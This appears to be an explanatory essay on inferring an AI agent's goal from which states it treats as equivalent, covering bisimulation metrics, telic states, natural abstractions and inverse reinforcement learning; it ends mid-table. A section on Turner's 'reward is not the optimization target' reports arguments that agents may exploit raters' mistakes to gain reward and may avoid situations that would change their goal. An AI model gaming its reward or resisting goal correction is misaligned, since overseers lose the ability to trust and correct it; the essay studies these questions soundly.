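The original metric and its lax version are the same for every agent, so they suit questions about the task. They capture what any agent might need to tell apart, whatever it ends up doing. Questions about a particular agent need the on-policy metric. *Stable Offline Value Function Learning with Bisimulation-based Representations* (Pavse, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses an on-policy measure of similarity in this way, to estimate the value of one fixed policy from recorded data. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*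 (2026) starts from the same recursion to measure how consistent language model agents are.

An on-policy distance doesn't reveal the agent's goal, because someone has to supply the reward function. Under the training rewards, the optimal agent and the agent that always goes left have identical distances in the seven training states, since they differ only in Mirror. If an observer instead supplies a reward of 1 for every left move outside End, the left-going agent's distances change. Red and Small merge, and Hall and Nine are only 0.9 apart. The metric gives the distances that an agent's behaviour produces under a given reward function, and the observer then has to find out which of the resulting patterns matches the agent's own.

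The distances also change during training, because they depend on the agent's policy. *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* shows that a small change in the policy can change the distances only by a limited amount, so those computed at one point in training stay roughly valid for a while.

### What the calculation costs

Exact distances take a lot of computation to find. Each round requires solving a separate transport problem for every pair of states and every action. With 100 states and 4 actions, that is about 40,000 problems per round, or half that if one uses the fact that the distance is symmetric. *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* estimates that, in the worst case, the total work grows slightly faster than the fifth power of the number of states, so ten times as many states means at least 100,000 times as much work. Computing distances to simplify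 a task can take more work than solving the task directly.

The on-policy metric reduces computation by a factor equal to the number of actions. If neither the world nor the policy is random, there are no transport problems to solve. Otherwise, one can solve them approximately. Calo and colleagues alternate rounds of the distance calculation with steps of the Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast approximate method for transport problems, instead of solving each problem fully. Zurek and colleagues used strategy iteration, a method from game theory, which needed far fewer rounds than the standard calculation in ten random test worlds.

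Other shortcuts change the distance itself. Ferns and colleagues tried a variant that treats all states that aren't bisimilar as equally far apart when it compares next-state probabilities. In a test on a 5 × 5 grid, it was 100 to 10,000 times faster. With γ at 0.9, however, it went abruptly from merging no states to merging all of them as the tolerance increased, so it is a poor measure of how similar two states are. MICo, a distance that researchers use mainly to train networks, pairs next states at random instead of finding the pairing with the smallest average distance.

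None of the exact methods can handle a video game, because nobody can list all its states. Castro trained a neural network to estimate the on-policy distance and tested it on agents that had learned to play Atari games. In one run of Space Invaders, the estimated distance from the opening frame peaked when the agent destroyed an alien. The most distant frames were typically ones where the agent was about to be killed. These distances reflect the game's score and the agent's play. They don't show that the agent itself represents those moments as different, although the network that estimated them took its input from one of the agent's layers.

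### Comparing states across different tasks

So far both states have belonged to the same decision process. Tao and colleagues extended the metric to states of two different processes, which may have different rewards, transitions and states. The formula is the same, except that it takes s's rewards and transitions from the first process and t's from the second. They proved that the extended distance is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality across three processes, and bounds how much the two states' optimal values can differ.

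This makes it possible to compare reward functions. If two processes have the same states and transitions but different rewards, we can measure the distance between each state in the first process and the same state in the second. For example, suppose the first process has the training rewards of the eight-state example and the second has a reward of 1 for every left move outside End. The distance is then 3 for Small, 8 for Nine, 9 each for Red, Blue and Change, 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 for Hall, 10 for Mirror and 0 for End. When only the rewards differ, the general upper bound on these distances is the largest difference in reward divided by 1 − γ. Here it is 100, ten times the true maximum.

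Mirror is the farthest from itself, and it is the only state where the two goals call for different actions. But this match is partly luck, because the distances depend heavily on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every training reward changes none of an agent's choices, yet it puts Red and Mirror each at distance 10 from themselves, as far as any state moved in the comparison with the left-going goal. An observer would have to fix a common scale before comparing goals. If every left move is worth 10 instead of 1, Red and Blue are at distance 0 from themselves, but Hall is as far from itself as Mirror is, even though both goals favour going left in Hall.

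Tao and colleagues also show that a policy that is optimal in one process loses at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest distance between corresponding states when it is judged by the other. For the agent that always goes left, judged by the training rewards, this limit is 20 × 10 = 200. Its actual loss is 10, in Mirror, which is the most any policy could lose in this task. *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025), by the same three researchers, reports that in random worlds with 20 states the loss never exceeded twice the largest distance. They have not proved that this always holds.

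The later paper also uses the lax version, which allows the two processes to have different actions. This can be a problem when comparing goals. A reward of 1 for going left and a reward of 1 for going right would be at distance 0 in all six rooms, even though they require opposite behaviour in each.

Tao and colleagues applied their distance to a problem that resembles choosing among candidate goals. They recorded data from a real wireless network serving a camera, a gaming laptop and a smartphone, and generated hundreds of candidate simulators. They then used the distance to pick the simulators closest to the real network, so that an agent trained in them would also do well on the real network. Their recordings included the rewards that the real network gave, but there is no such record of an agent's hidden goal. An observer can measure how far the training objective is from any other written-down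 reward function, and can use the result to choose states in which to test the agent. But the observer can't measure how far either of them is from the agent's actual goal.

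## Why would an agent's goal shape which states it tells apart?

Nobody can measure an agent's goal directly, but an observer can often find out which states the agent treats as the same. To infer the goal from these groupings, we have to assume that what an agent wants affects which states it tells apart. This assumption holds in the eight-state example because the rewards determine the classes. It is less clear whether it holds for an agent that has formed its own categories. Some cognitive scientists think that goals create the categories, while some AI alignment researchers suspect that most of them come from the world, whatever the agent wants.

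### Goals as rankings of experience

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, tie categories to goals as tightly as possible. Their starting point is an experience, which is a finite sequence of observations and actions, h = o₁, a₁, …, oₙ, aₙ. Because the world and the agent can both behave randomly, a policy produces a probability distribution over many possible experiences. A goal g is a preference ordering over such distributions. If A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as A, the two are equivalent, written A ~ B. A telic state (from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose) is a class of distributions that the goal ranks equal. The full set of telic states is

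S_g = Δ(H) / ~_g

where H is the set of all finite experiences, Δ(H) is the set of probability distributions over them, and the slash means "divided into classes of equivalents".

In their example, someone can walk to a park by six routes. If only reaching the park matters, all six are equally good and form one telic state. If the walker also wants a coffee on the way, the routes split into two telic states, those that pass the café and those that don't. The split shows that the café matters to the walker but not how, because someone trying to give up coffee would divide the routes the same way and prefer the ones that avoid the café.

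A telic state is a class of whole courses of experience, whereas a state in the usual sense is the agent's situation at one moment. The two are connected because starting in a given state and following a policy produces a distribution over experiences. If the goal is to maximise expected discounted reward, a special case in the telic account, two such distributions rank equally exactly when their values are equal. So for an optimal agent in the eight-state example, two starting states lead to the same telic state exactly when they are in the same class of the V* grouping.

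The idea comes from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we class different objects as cups because they all serve our purpose of drinking. Amir and colleagues likewise hold that agents construct telic states to suit a goal rather than discovering them in the world. On this view, every distinction an agent draws reflects something it cares about. This is true by definition, but whether the categories in a brain or a neural network are telic states is still an open question.

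They offer some predictions, which they call speculative. The brain should represent the motivational side of two experiences differently only if the person prefers one of them. Two hand movements towards the same button should be represented differently in areas that handle movement and sensation, but more similarly at conceptual levels. So even on this account, a goal need not show in every part of the system.

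Exact ties are rare in practice, so Amir and colleagues let an agent ignore differences of up to ε in the probability of a desired outcome. The goal then doesn't determine a single set of classes, which is also true of approximate Q* groupings.

### Learning to reach a preferred class

In this framework, an agent learns by moving its policy towards a class it prefers. If P_π is the distribution over experiences that policy π produces, the telic distance from π to a class S is

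R = the smallest D(P ‖ P_π) over all distributions P in S

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of P(h) × ln(P(h)/P_π(h)) over all experiences h. By Sanov's theorem, the chance that N experiences produced by π will look like a sample from S shrinks roughly as e^(−NR). The agent adjusts its policy in small steps that reduce R.

For example, suppose a walker passes the café on 20% of walks and would be equally happy with any rate of 80% or more. The nearest acceptable rate is 80%, so the telic distance is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ 0.83. The walker has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the café on at least eight of the next ten walks. If the walker's rate rises to 50%, the distance falls to 0.19 and that chance rises to about 1 in 18.

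Sometimes a preferred class is too far away for an agent that can change its policy only a little at a time. Amir and colleagues give an algorithm that then inserts an intermediate class and revises the goal to rank it between the present class and the distant one. Similarly, a chess player may aim to control the centre in the opening because checkmate is too many moves away to plan for. This revision makes it harder for an observer to infer the original goal, because some of the agent's distinctions will reflect how fast it can learn as well as what it originally wanted.

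Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, applied the framework to rats that chose between two wells of sugar water. At any given time, one well delivered the water sooner or gave more of it. The researchers assumed that each rat's goal was a weighted sum of three preferences: large amounts over small, short delays over long, and the right-hand well over the left. They looked for the weights that gave the rat's own history the highest score. Real rats had larger weights on amount and speed than simulated rats that chose at random.

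This is weak evidence about goals. The squares of the weights had to add up to 1, and under that rule the best-scoring weights are always proportional to the rat's average results. A rat that mostly got quick deliveries therefore counts as wanting quick deliveries. A goal outside the assumed family could not have been found. The researchers also computed the telic states from the inferred goal instead of measuring how the rats themselves grouped states. The closest evidence of the rats' own grouping was a correlation, in one rat, between its reaction times and its computed telic state.

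### Categories that outlast the values behind them

An agent's categories may also preserve what it used to care about. Aronowitz (2025), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, imagines Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and is now an atheist. Her stated values (what she says she cares about) are secular, and her feelings agree with them. Yet when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and she counts a new day from sunset. These habits affect what she does, because asking "spicy or not?" might have led to a different lunch. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent, because she has dropped her old values in one sense but kept them in the way she divides up her options.

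The opposing view is that categories merely reflect values held elsewhere in the mind. Aronowitz accepts this for some artificial agents. Suppose a designer builds robots for hedge mazes and gives each one the state space that scores highest on

expected result of the best plan it allows − cost of planning with it

A robot that trims a hedge maze needs to represent the height and length of the hedges. One that finds its way out needs only a floor plan, and one that clears the paths needs the position and weight of each obstacle. Someone who saw only the three state spaces could match them to the three jobs. Knowing more about the mazes and the robots' limits would rule out more of the possible reward functions. This is close to a best case for inferring a goal from a grouping, and it works because the designer chose each state space to suit the reward.

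Human categories have many other sources. People tend to perceive a new event when someone walks indoors or something surprising happens, whatever they want at the time. In one experiment that Aronowitz cites, French speakers watching videos tended to mark a new event when a movement changed direction, but German speakers did not, which fits how the two languages use verbs of motion. Redrawing one's categories after every change of values would also take a lot of effort, since older memories use the old ones. For these reasons, Aronowitz argues that categories are part of what it is to value something, and that we cannot derive them from a person's current rewards.

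The evidence supports the claim about sources better than the claim about values. A habit of German grammar isn't obviously something German speakers care about, and Aronowitz found no experiments on whether people's categories still reflect values they have abandoned.

If Aronowitz is right, Masha's categories reveal something about her that her current rewards do not. But an observer who inferred her present goal from those categories would think she was still religious. A neural network that developers train on one task and then retrain on another might similarly keep distinctions from the first task.

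### Concepts that any agent would need

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that useful categories come mostly from the world. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, he sets out the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that many different kinds of agent under selection pressure in the same world will arrive at roughly the same concepts. Under this hypothesis, these are mostly the concepts humans use, and they capture the information about a thing that still matters far away from it.

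*Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review of this research, gives the example of a mouse fleeing a cat. The mouse gains nothing by tracking each of the cat's hairs, because noise soon hides any effect they have. It does need to know where the cat is and which way the cat is moving, and so would agents with many other goals involving the cat. Wentworth points out that a baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. He estimates that without some prior idea of which groupings are worth a word, the baby would need about 2 to the power of a million examples.

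If the hypothesis is true, a grouping may reveal little about any one agent's goal. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds of goal 1 over goal 2 after seeing the grouping = odds before × P(grouping | goal 1) / P(grouping | goal 2)

If both goals would lead an agent to the same grouping, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

This is a bigger problem for groupings based on a network's internal activity than for groupings based on its value outputs, because agents with the same concepts can assign different values to the same states.

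The theory behind the hypothesis has large gaps. Wentworth's main result, the telephone theorem, applies to worlds where things directly affect only what is near them. It shows that information survives over arbitrarily long distances only if each step conserves it almost perfectly. He acknowledges that this mathematics does not yet address which agents will converge. *Natural Abstractions* adds that the theorem describes an infinite limit, while the concepts we use are more local. For example, a gear's speed matters across a room but not in another galaxy.

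The definitions also depend on how we describe the system. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Each particle's position carries information about the other's, so this information should count as a natural abstraction. But we could equally well describe the pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles, and the shared information may then disappear. The experimental evidence is mixed. Different image networks often learn similar features, but the review cites work in which networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different representations.

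*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) uses a thought experiment to argue that agents with different goals can form different concepts. Two agents, identical except for their goals, see a six-by-six grid of pixels and can move a cursor and flip pixels between black and white. Agent A gets a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. Agent B gets a point for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black pixel in the inner square. If both have to use short programs, A should end up with the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B with "rim" and "inner square". The essay does not report a trial with real agents.

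Wentworth replied that a lack of convergence between agents with different goals is "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" his hypothesis. But he expects full convergence only among agents with general-purpose abilities, and this game doesn't require such abilities. He thinks narrower agents will use different subsets of one fixed set of natural concepts.

His reply still allows that an observer could infer something about a narrow agent's goals from the concepts it uses, but the observer would learn less as agents became more general. Suppose a third agent has to be ready for either scoring rule. It needs four classes: top rim, top inner, bottom rim and bottom inner. These classes would be the same whichever rule it was following, so an observer could not infer its current goal from them.

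### Convergence under shared conditions

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, defends the weaker claim that learning systems should arrive at similar concepts when they have similar data, pressures and goals. In the same way, sharks and dolphins had very different ancestors but have similar shapes because both had to swim fast through water. Squid, which have no backbone, hunt in the same sea but look nothing like sharks. So convergence can also depend on details of the learner.

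Image classifiers, for example, usually identify apples as people do, but a little carefully chosen noise can make a network classify an apple as a toaster with high confidence, even though a person still sees an apple. The essay describes experiments by Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. Turning an elephant into a dinosaur, for instance, required making it green and adding spikes. The human-like concept therefore depended on a detail of the network's design.

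One commenter found the distinction from natural abstractions unclear, because the most important pressures, to predict well and to use few resources, apply to nearly every agent. But which hypothesis is right matters for inferring goals, because if convergence depends partly on agents trying to do similar things, agents with different goals can form different concepts. The apple and toaster examples suggest that this difference may not show in ordinary situations. Two agents could group every familiar state the same way and still group strange ones differently.

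### Does training make reward the goal?

Even if goals do shape groupings, a trained agent's goal may not be to get reward. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that it usually won't be. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the success, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. If the robot was not thinking about the button, the press does not strengthen any interest in it. The robot may later find out what the button does and still have no reason to press it.

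Turner answers the common objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets reward only for reaching a certain place, and that place is the only red thing around, training also selects for reaching red things.

The two possible goals correspond to different groupings. In one possible outcome, the rubbish is in the bin but nobody presses the button. In another, somebody presses the button while the rubbish is still on the floor. An agent that wants reward would group the second outcome with its past successes, while an agent that wants the rubbish in the bin would group the first with them. If neither outcome occurs in training, the two agents can group all the states they have met in the same way.

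Textbook theorems prove that certain algorithms find the policy with the most reward if they take every state into account. Value iteration on the eight-state example would find the 10 in Mirror even if no agent had ever been there. An agent that learns only from its own experience is not guaranteed to find it. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely without planning ahead with a model of the world.

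Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, gave the best reply in the comments. He argued that if an agent understands its situation well, a policy of doing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more than a policy of completing the task, so training should favour the first policy over time. The two would earn the same only if the reward matched the task perfectly, which he considers an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden added that an agent trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will reward. For instance, the robot's trainer might sometimes press the button when the rubbish is merely out of sight.

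Steve Byrnes answered that an agent might adopt the task as its goal early in training, while task and reward still coincide, and then avoid situations that would change that goal. He also noted that other features of training can outweigh a small difference in reward. So the dispute is largely about how often and how early reward and task differ during training. Christiano's reply is strongest where fallible people or automatic graders give the reward and the agent is capable enough to predict their mistakes. In a 2026 proposal that falls between the two positions, de Font Reaulx treats reward signals as evidence about a more basic value, which the mind represents as its target.

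Turner's argument doesn't weaken the link between goals and groupings. If anything, it makes groupings more useful, because we could no longer look up an agent's goal in its reward function. But a grouping computed from the training reward may then be the wrong standard for judging what an agent wants. In the comments, Turner adds that a partly trained agent may be a collection of habits triggered by different situations. Such an agent might have no single ranking of outcomes, and therefore no telic states.

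### Two agents with different goals

These positions lead to different expectations about agents A and B in the pixel game.

| Position | Will A and B tell different states apart? |
|---|---|
| Telic states (Amir and colleagues) | Yes. A separates top from bottom and B separates rim from inner square, and neither needs any further distinction between positions. |
| Categories as part of valuing (Aronowitz) | Usually, but partly because of their histories. Two agents with the same current goal could differ as well. |
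| Natural abstractions (Wentworth) | Narrow agents may use different subsets of the same concepts. Highly general agents should have nearly all of them in common. |
| Convergent abstractions | They will have much in common if their design and data are similar. The different goals can still separate them, perhaps only in unusual states. |
| Reward is not the target (Turner) | It depends on what training reinforced. Different rewards could produce the same goal, and the same reward could produce different goals. |

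One could test these expectations by training several agents on each scoring rule and comparing how they group states. If the groupings differed greatly between the rules but only slightly within each rule, that would favour the telic account. If highly general agents had nearly the same concepts under both rules, that would favour Wentworth. If agents trained on the same rule differed greatly, that would fit Aronowitz or Turner, and an observer could then neither infer an agent's goal from its reward function nor assume that every distinction the agent draws serves its present goal.

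## How much of a goal can be worked out from a grouping alone?

An observer who knows exactly which states an agent treats as the same, and knows that the agent's goal produced this grouping, may still be unable to identify the reward function, because many reward functions can produce the same grouping. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) treat any evidence about a goal as a function that takes a reward function and returns something observable, such as a policy or a grouping of states. If two reward functions return the same thing, no amount of that evidence can tell them apart. We can therefore find out how much a grouping reveals by looking for changes to the rewards that leave the grouping unchanged.

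The eight-state example has 16 rewards, one for each state-action pair. The observer learns from the bisimulation grouping that Red and Blue give equal rewards for going left and equal rewards for going right. These two equations leave 14 numbers free to take any values that don't make other states interchangeable. The Q* grouping gives four equations, two for Red and Blue and two for Hall and Nine, and leaves 12 numbers free.

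A coarser grouping rules out more possible goals. If the hallway from Abel's example is 10 cells wide and 50 long, and the agent has four actions, there are 2,000 rewards, one for each action in each cell. If the agent treats all the cells in a row as bisimilar, those rewards can have at most 200 different values. But the grouping doesn't show whether the agent wants to reach the exit or stay away from it.

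### Seeking and avoiding

Bisimulation compares rewards only for equality, and the bisimulation metric uses only the size of their differences. Reversing the sign of every reward changes neither, so an agent that collects coins and one that avoids them have the same bisimulation classes and distances. The lax metric, which allows relabelled actions, does not distinguish them either.

The Q* grouping does change:

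| State | Q* for left, right | Q* for left, right with all signs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Red, Blue | 10, 0 | −10, 0 |
| Mirror | 0, 10 | 0, −10 |
| Small | 4, 0 | −4, 0 |
| Nine | 9, 0 | −9, 0 |
| Change | 10, 3 | −10, −3 |
| Hall | 9, 0 | 0, 0 |
| End | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Reversing the rewards moves Hall from Nine's class to End's. A reward-seeking agent in Hall can expect the 10 from Red. An agent with the reversed rewards can enter Red and choose the side with a reward of 0, so both of Hall's doors are worth 0 to it. There are still six classes, so the observer has to look at which states each class contains to tell the two agents apart.

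Reversing the signs changes the values even more. Seven of the eight states are then worth 0, and Change is worth −3 because it is the only room where both sides carry a penalty. An agent that can usually avoid what it dislikes will give most states the same value, however strong the dislike.

No grouping can separate an agent that perfectly maximises a reward function from one that perfectly minimises its negative. They do the same thing in every state, and their action values differ only in sign. This matters if the observer isn't sure that the agent is competent. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a related result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. Suppose an algorithm uses the same data to learn both what an agent wants and how its wants lead to behaviour, and prefers explanations that are simple overall.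 Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some degenerate solutions will always remain.

### Relabelling the rewards

The bisimulation classes stay the same even if we replace the example's five reward numbers (0, 3, 4, 9 and 10) with any five distinct numbers, in any order, because two rewards will be equal exactly when they were equal before. For instance, swapping 0 and 10 makes right the better side in Red and left the better side in Mirror. It also makes End worth 100, because the agent now gets 10 there at every step.

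Distances rule out most of these relabellings. For example, the swap changes the distance between Red and Nine from 1 to 9. But the metric compares left only with left and right only with right, so we can add a different constant to each action's rewards without changing any distance. If we add 20 to every reward for going right, including in End, the best policy is to go right everywhere, whereas in the original task right is the better choice only in Mirror. The lax metric's distances would change, because it also compares left with right.

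### Shaping the rewards

Potential-based shaping changes the rewards without changing the best policy. It starts with a potential, which is a number Φ(s) for each state, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Developers use it to speed up learning, for instance by paying an agent for progress towards a distant target. Over a whole run, the discounted additions cancel except for the first:

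−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − … = −Φ(s₀)

The total falls by the potential of the starting state, whatever the agent does. Every action value in that state therefore falls by the same amount, and the best action stays the best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, also proves a converse. Any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, can make the agent act worse unless we assume more about the world.

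Suppose Blue has a potential of 5 and every other state has a potential of 0. Blue's rewards become 5 for left and −5 for right, and its value falls from 10 to 5. No other state leads to Blue, so nothing else changes. Red and Blue are no longer bisimilar, and their Q* and V* now differ, but the agent behaves exactly as before. A split between two states therefore doesn't show that the agent will act differently in them.

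If each state's potential equals its V*, every state's value becomes 0, and grouping by value puts all eight states in one class. We can give the states any values U(s), with End kept at 0, by setting the potential to V*(s) − U(s). For example, we could make Small worth 100 and every other room worth 1, and the agent would still go left in Small and right in Mirror. So a grouping by V* doesn't limit which actions are best, and the seven states other than End could group by V* in any way even if we knew all the best actions.

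The gaps between a state's action values are a safer basis for predicting behaviour, because shaping doesn't affect them. In the example, grouping by these gaps gives the same six classes as grouping by Q*, and these classes stay the same after any shaping.

### Every grouping suits some goal

Any grouping that has no more classes than the agent has actions makes sense for some goal, so an observer can't rule out any of these groupings. The goal can be constructed simply, using an agent that sees a situation, remembers only which class it belongs to, and then acts once.

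1. Divide the situations into k classes in any way, where k is at most the number of actions.
2. Assign a different action to each class.
3. Let the agent's utility be 1 if it takes the action assigned to the situation's class, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that uses this division can earn 1 every time. An agent that merges two situations from different classes must act the same way in both, so it will sometimes earn 0. Any division that does equally well must therefore keep all k classes apart, and this is the only division into k classes that does so.

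The eight states of the example can be divided into two classes in 127 ways, and each is the best two-class grouping for some goal. This remains true when the agent acts repeatedly. If it gets a reward of 1 for taking the assigned action in any state, including End, it can collect 1 at every step. Every state is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the transitions don't affect which action is best.

The same division also fits the opposite goal. If we swap the actions assigned to the two classes, so that the agent gets 1 for going right wherever it used to get 1 for going left, it needs the same two classes but does the opposite in every state. With k classes and k actions, there are k! ways to assign a different action to each class, or 120 for five classes.

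### When different goals favour the same grouping

By the Blackwell informativeness theorem, one grouping is at least as good as another for every goal exactly when we can produce the second from the first by merging classes. (For soft groupings, we may also scramble the labels at random.) If merging is enough, an agent with the first grouping can imitate anything an agent with the second can do. Otherwise, the first grouping must merge two situations that the second keeps apart. Applying the construction above to the second grouping's classes then gives a goal for which the second is better.

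If any goal is possible, one grouping is better than another for every goal only when it makes all the same distinctions and more. When two groupings each separate states that the other puts together, each is better for some goal, so the grouping an agent uses is evidence about what it wants.

Agreement is more common when goals concern only outcomes and the same outcome can come about in several ways. Suppose there are 20 equally likely situations, arranged in four rows and five columns. The agent can bring about any outcome by naming either the current row, which works 99% of the time, or the current column, which always works. An agent that can distinguish only four classes should group by row, because four classes can pick out at most four of the five columns, so naming the column would work only 80% of the time. An agent that can distinguish five classes should group by column. These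 groupings are best whichever outcome the agent wants to bring about.

An observer of such an agent could work out how many classes it can hold, but not its goal. The two groupings also share no information, because we can't infer anything about the column from the row. So even when agents with different goals converge on the same concepts, as Wentworth expects, a more capable agent may converge on different ones.

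### Recovering the reward from Q*

If the observer has the Q* numbers themselves and also knows the transitions and the discount factor, the reward follows exactly. It is enough to rearrange the equation for Q*:

r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)

Going left is worth 9 in both Hall and Nine. From Hall it leads to Red, so the reward is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. From Nine it leads to End, so the reward is 9 − 0.9 × 0 = 9. The calculation separates the two states that the grouping merged. It also reveals any shaping, since shaping changes the Q* values.

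Small errors in the Q* estimates lead to small errors in the inferred rewards. If every Q* estimate is within 0.05 of the truth, every inferred reward is within 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095. A wrong discount factor can cause larger errors. An observer who used 0.8 instead of 0.9 would conclude that going left from Hall gives a reward of 1.

A drawback of the formula is that it always gives an answer, because any table of action values, even random numbers, is the Q* of exactly one reward function of this form. An observer who puts a badly trained network's outputs into the formula will therefore get a reward function, whether or not the agent is pursuing it. Because any table works, the Q* grouping also leaves 12 numbers free, two for each of its six classes, and we can calculate the rewards from them.

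The observer should also use the transitions the agent expects, which may differ from the real ones. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that going left from Hall leads to Small. It will value that action at 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. An observer who uses the real transition, to Red, will calculate a reward of 3.6 − 9 = −5.4 and wrongly conclude that the agent dislikes going left there.

An observer can learn what an agent expects by giving it many goals and watching what it does. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the policy of an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals determines an approximate model of its world's transitions. The observer offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and infers from its first action which one is more likely to succeed. For a transition with probability 0.5, the estimate is within 0.1 if the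 agent is optimal and can handle sequences of 51 subgoals. But the observer has to set the goals, so the method doesn't directly apply to an agent with one hidden goal, even though inferring that goal would normally require a model of the world.

Rewards may also depend on where the agent lands. Suppose an action leads to Red or Blue with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either outcome has the same average as a reward of 2 for Red and 0 for Blue, so both reward functions give the same Q*. If the world changed so that the action always led to Red, the first would still give 1 but the second would give 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward function that fits the old Q* can have any average reward in the new world.

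### What behaviour adds

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour, and it has similar limits. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, published by Ng and Russell in 2000, describes all the reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal. For rewards that depend only on the state, Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition as follows, for every action a:

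(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

R is the list of rewards, P_π is the table of transition probabilities under the observed policy, P_a is the same table for an agent that always takes action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the list of state values under the observed policy. From every state, the observed policy must lead to next states worth at least as much, on average, as those that action a would lead to. A reward of 0 everywhere always satisfies this condition, because every state then has a value of 0 and no action leads to better states than another.

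Amin and Singh call some of this ambiguity representational. Multiplying every reward by a positive number, as in switching from dollars to cents, or adding the same constant to each changes only how the goal is expressed, and they argue that the observer loses nothing by ignoring this ambiguity. They call the rest experimental because the observer can reduce it by watching the agent in other environments.

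The comparison with currency has an exception. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) points out that adding a constant to the rewards is harmless only if the agent can't affect how long an episode lasts. Suppose reaching End stops the task, so its reward stays 0, and we subtract 12 from every other reward. Red's value falls to −2. Going left from Hall is then worth −12 + 0.9 × (−2) = −13.8 and going right is worth −12, so the agent goes straight to End.

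In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent takes a shortest path to a square x in a maze. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y that lies on some of the shortest paths. Watching it in other mazes shows that it also values y, because it goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four. An observer who could read the agent's Q* numbers wouldn't need the other mazes, since a reward at y would raise the values of actions that lead there.

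If the observer can design the environments freely, a few are enough to estimate every state's reward. Amin and Singh's algorithm first finds the most and least rewarding states by offering the agent a choice between pairs of states, which halves the number of candidates each time. Then, in every other state, it offers the agent a choice between staying put and a gamble between the best and worst states. It narrows down each state's reward by adjusting the odds. For eight states and an accuracy of 1% of the range, this takes about 13 environments: three to find the best state, three to find the worst, and seven to adjust the odds.

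Changing the environment can also expose shaping. In Hall, the agent whose rewards we shaped with a potential equal to V* gets 0 for going left and −9 for going right. If we swap Hall's two doors but keep these rewards attached to the actions, it still goes left, now into End, while an agent with the original rewards goes right to reach Red. If the shaping depended on where the agent landed, both would go right. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, shows more generally that observing an agent in sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, reduces the ambiguity.

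An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its goal than a perfect one. A common model assumes that the agent picks each action with a probability proportional to e^Q, so it rarely makes mistakes that lose much value. Such an agent goes left about 22,000 times as often as right in Red, but only about 55 times as often in Small. A perfect agent always goes left in both. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that these odds depend only on differences between actions in the same state, so raising all of a state's action values equally doesn't affect the agent's choices there. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if rewards depend only on the state and action, the remaining ambiguity is exactly potential-based shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewards in situations the agent never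 reaches can also be anything, which would include Mirror if the agent never went there.

Economists remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in each state. All the other rewards then follow from the odds, the transitions and the discount factor. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) gives the example of a study of bus-engine replacement, in which the cost of a new engine was part of the model. When a trained agent's goal is unknown, nobody can supply such a reward with confidence.

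A grouping can remove part of the ambiguity when it is combined with other evidence. Skalse and colleagues show that two sources of evidence together narrow down the possible goals further than either does alone if each settles something that the other leaves open. Behaviour shows whether an agent seeks or avoids coins, which the bisimulation classes can't show. Behaviour can't rule out the potential of 5 on Blue, but the classes can, because that potential would have put Blue and Red in different classes.

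When the observer knows how random the agent is, the potential of each state is still a free number after observing the agent's behaviour. If the observer also knows the Q* grouping, all states in a class must have the same potential, so only one free number per class remains. This reduces the number of free numbers from eight to six in the example, and from 500 to 50 in the hallway if every cell in a row has the same Q*.

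The table below shows what an observer can work out from each kind of evidence when rewards depend only on the state and action.

| Evidence | What the observer can work out | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
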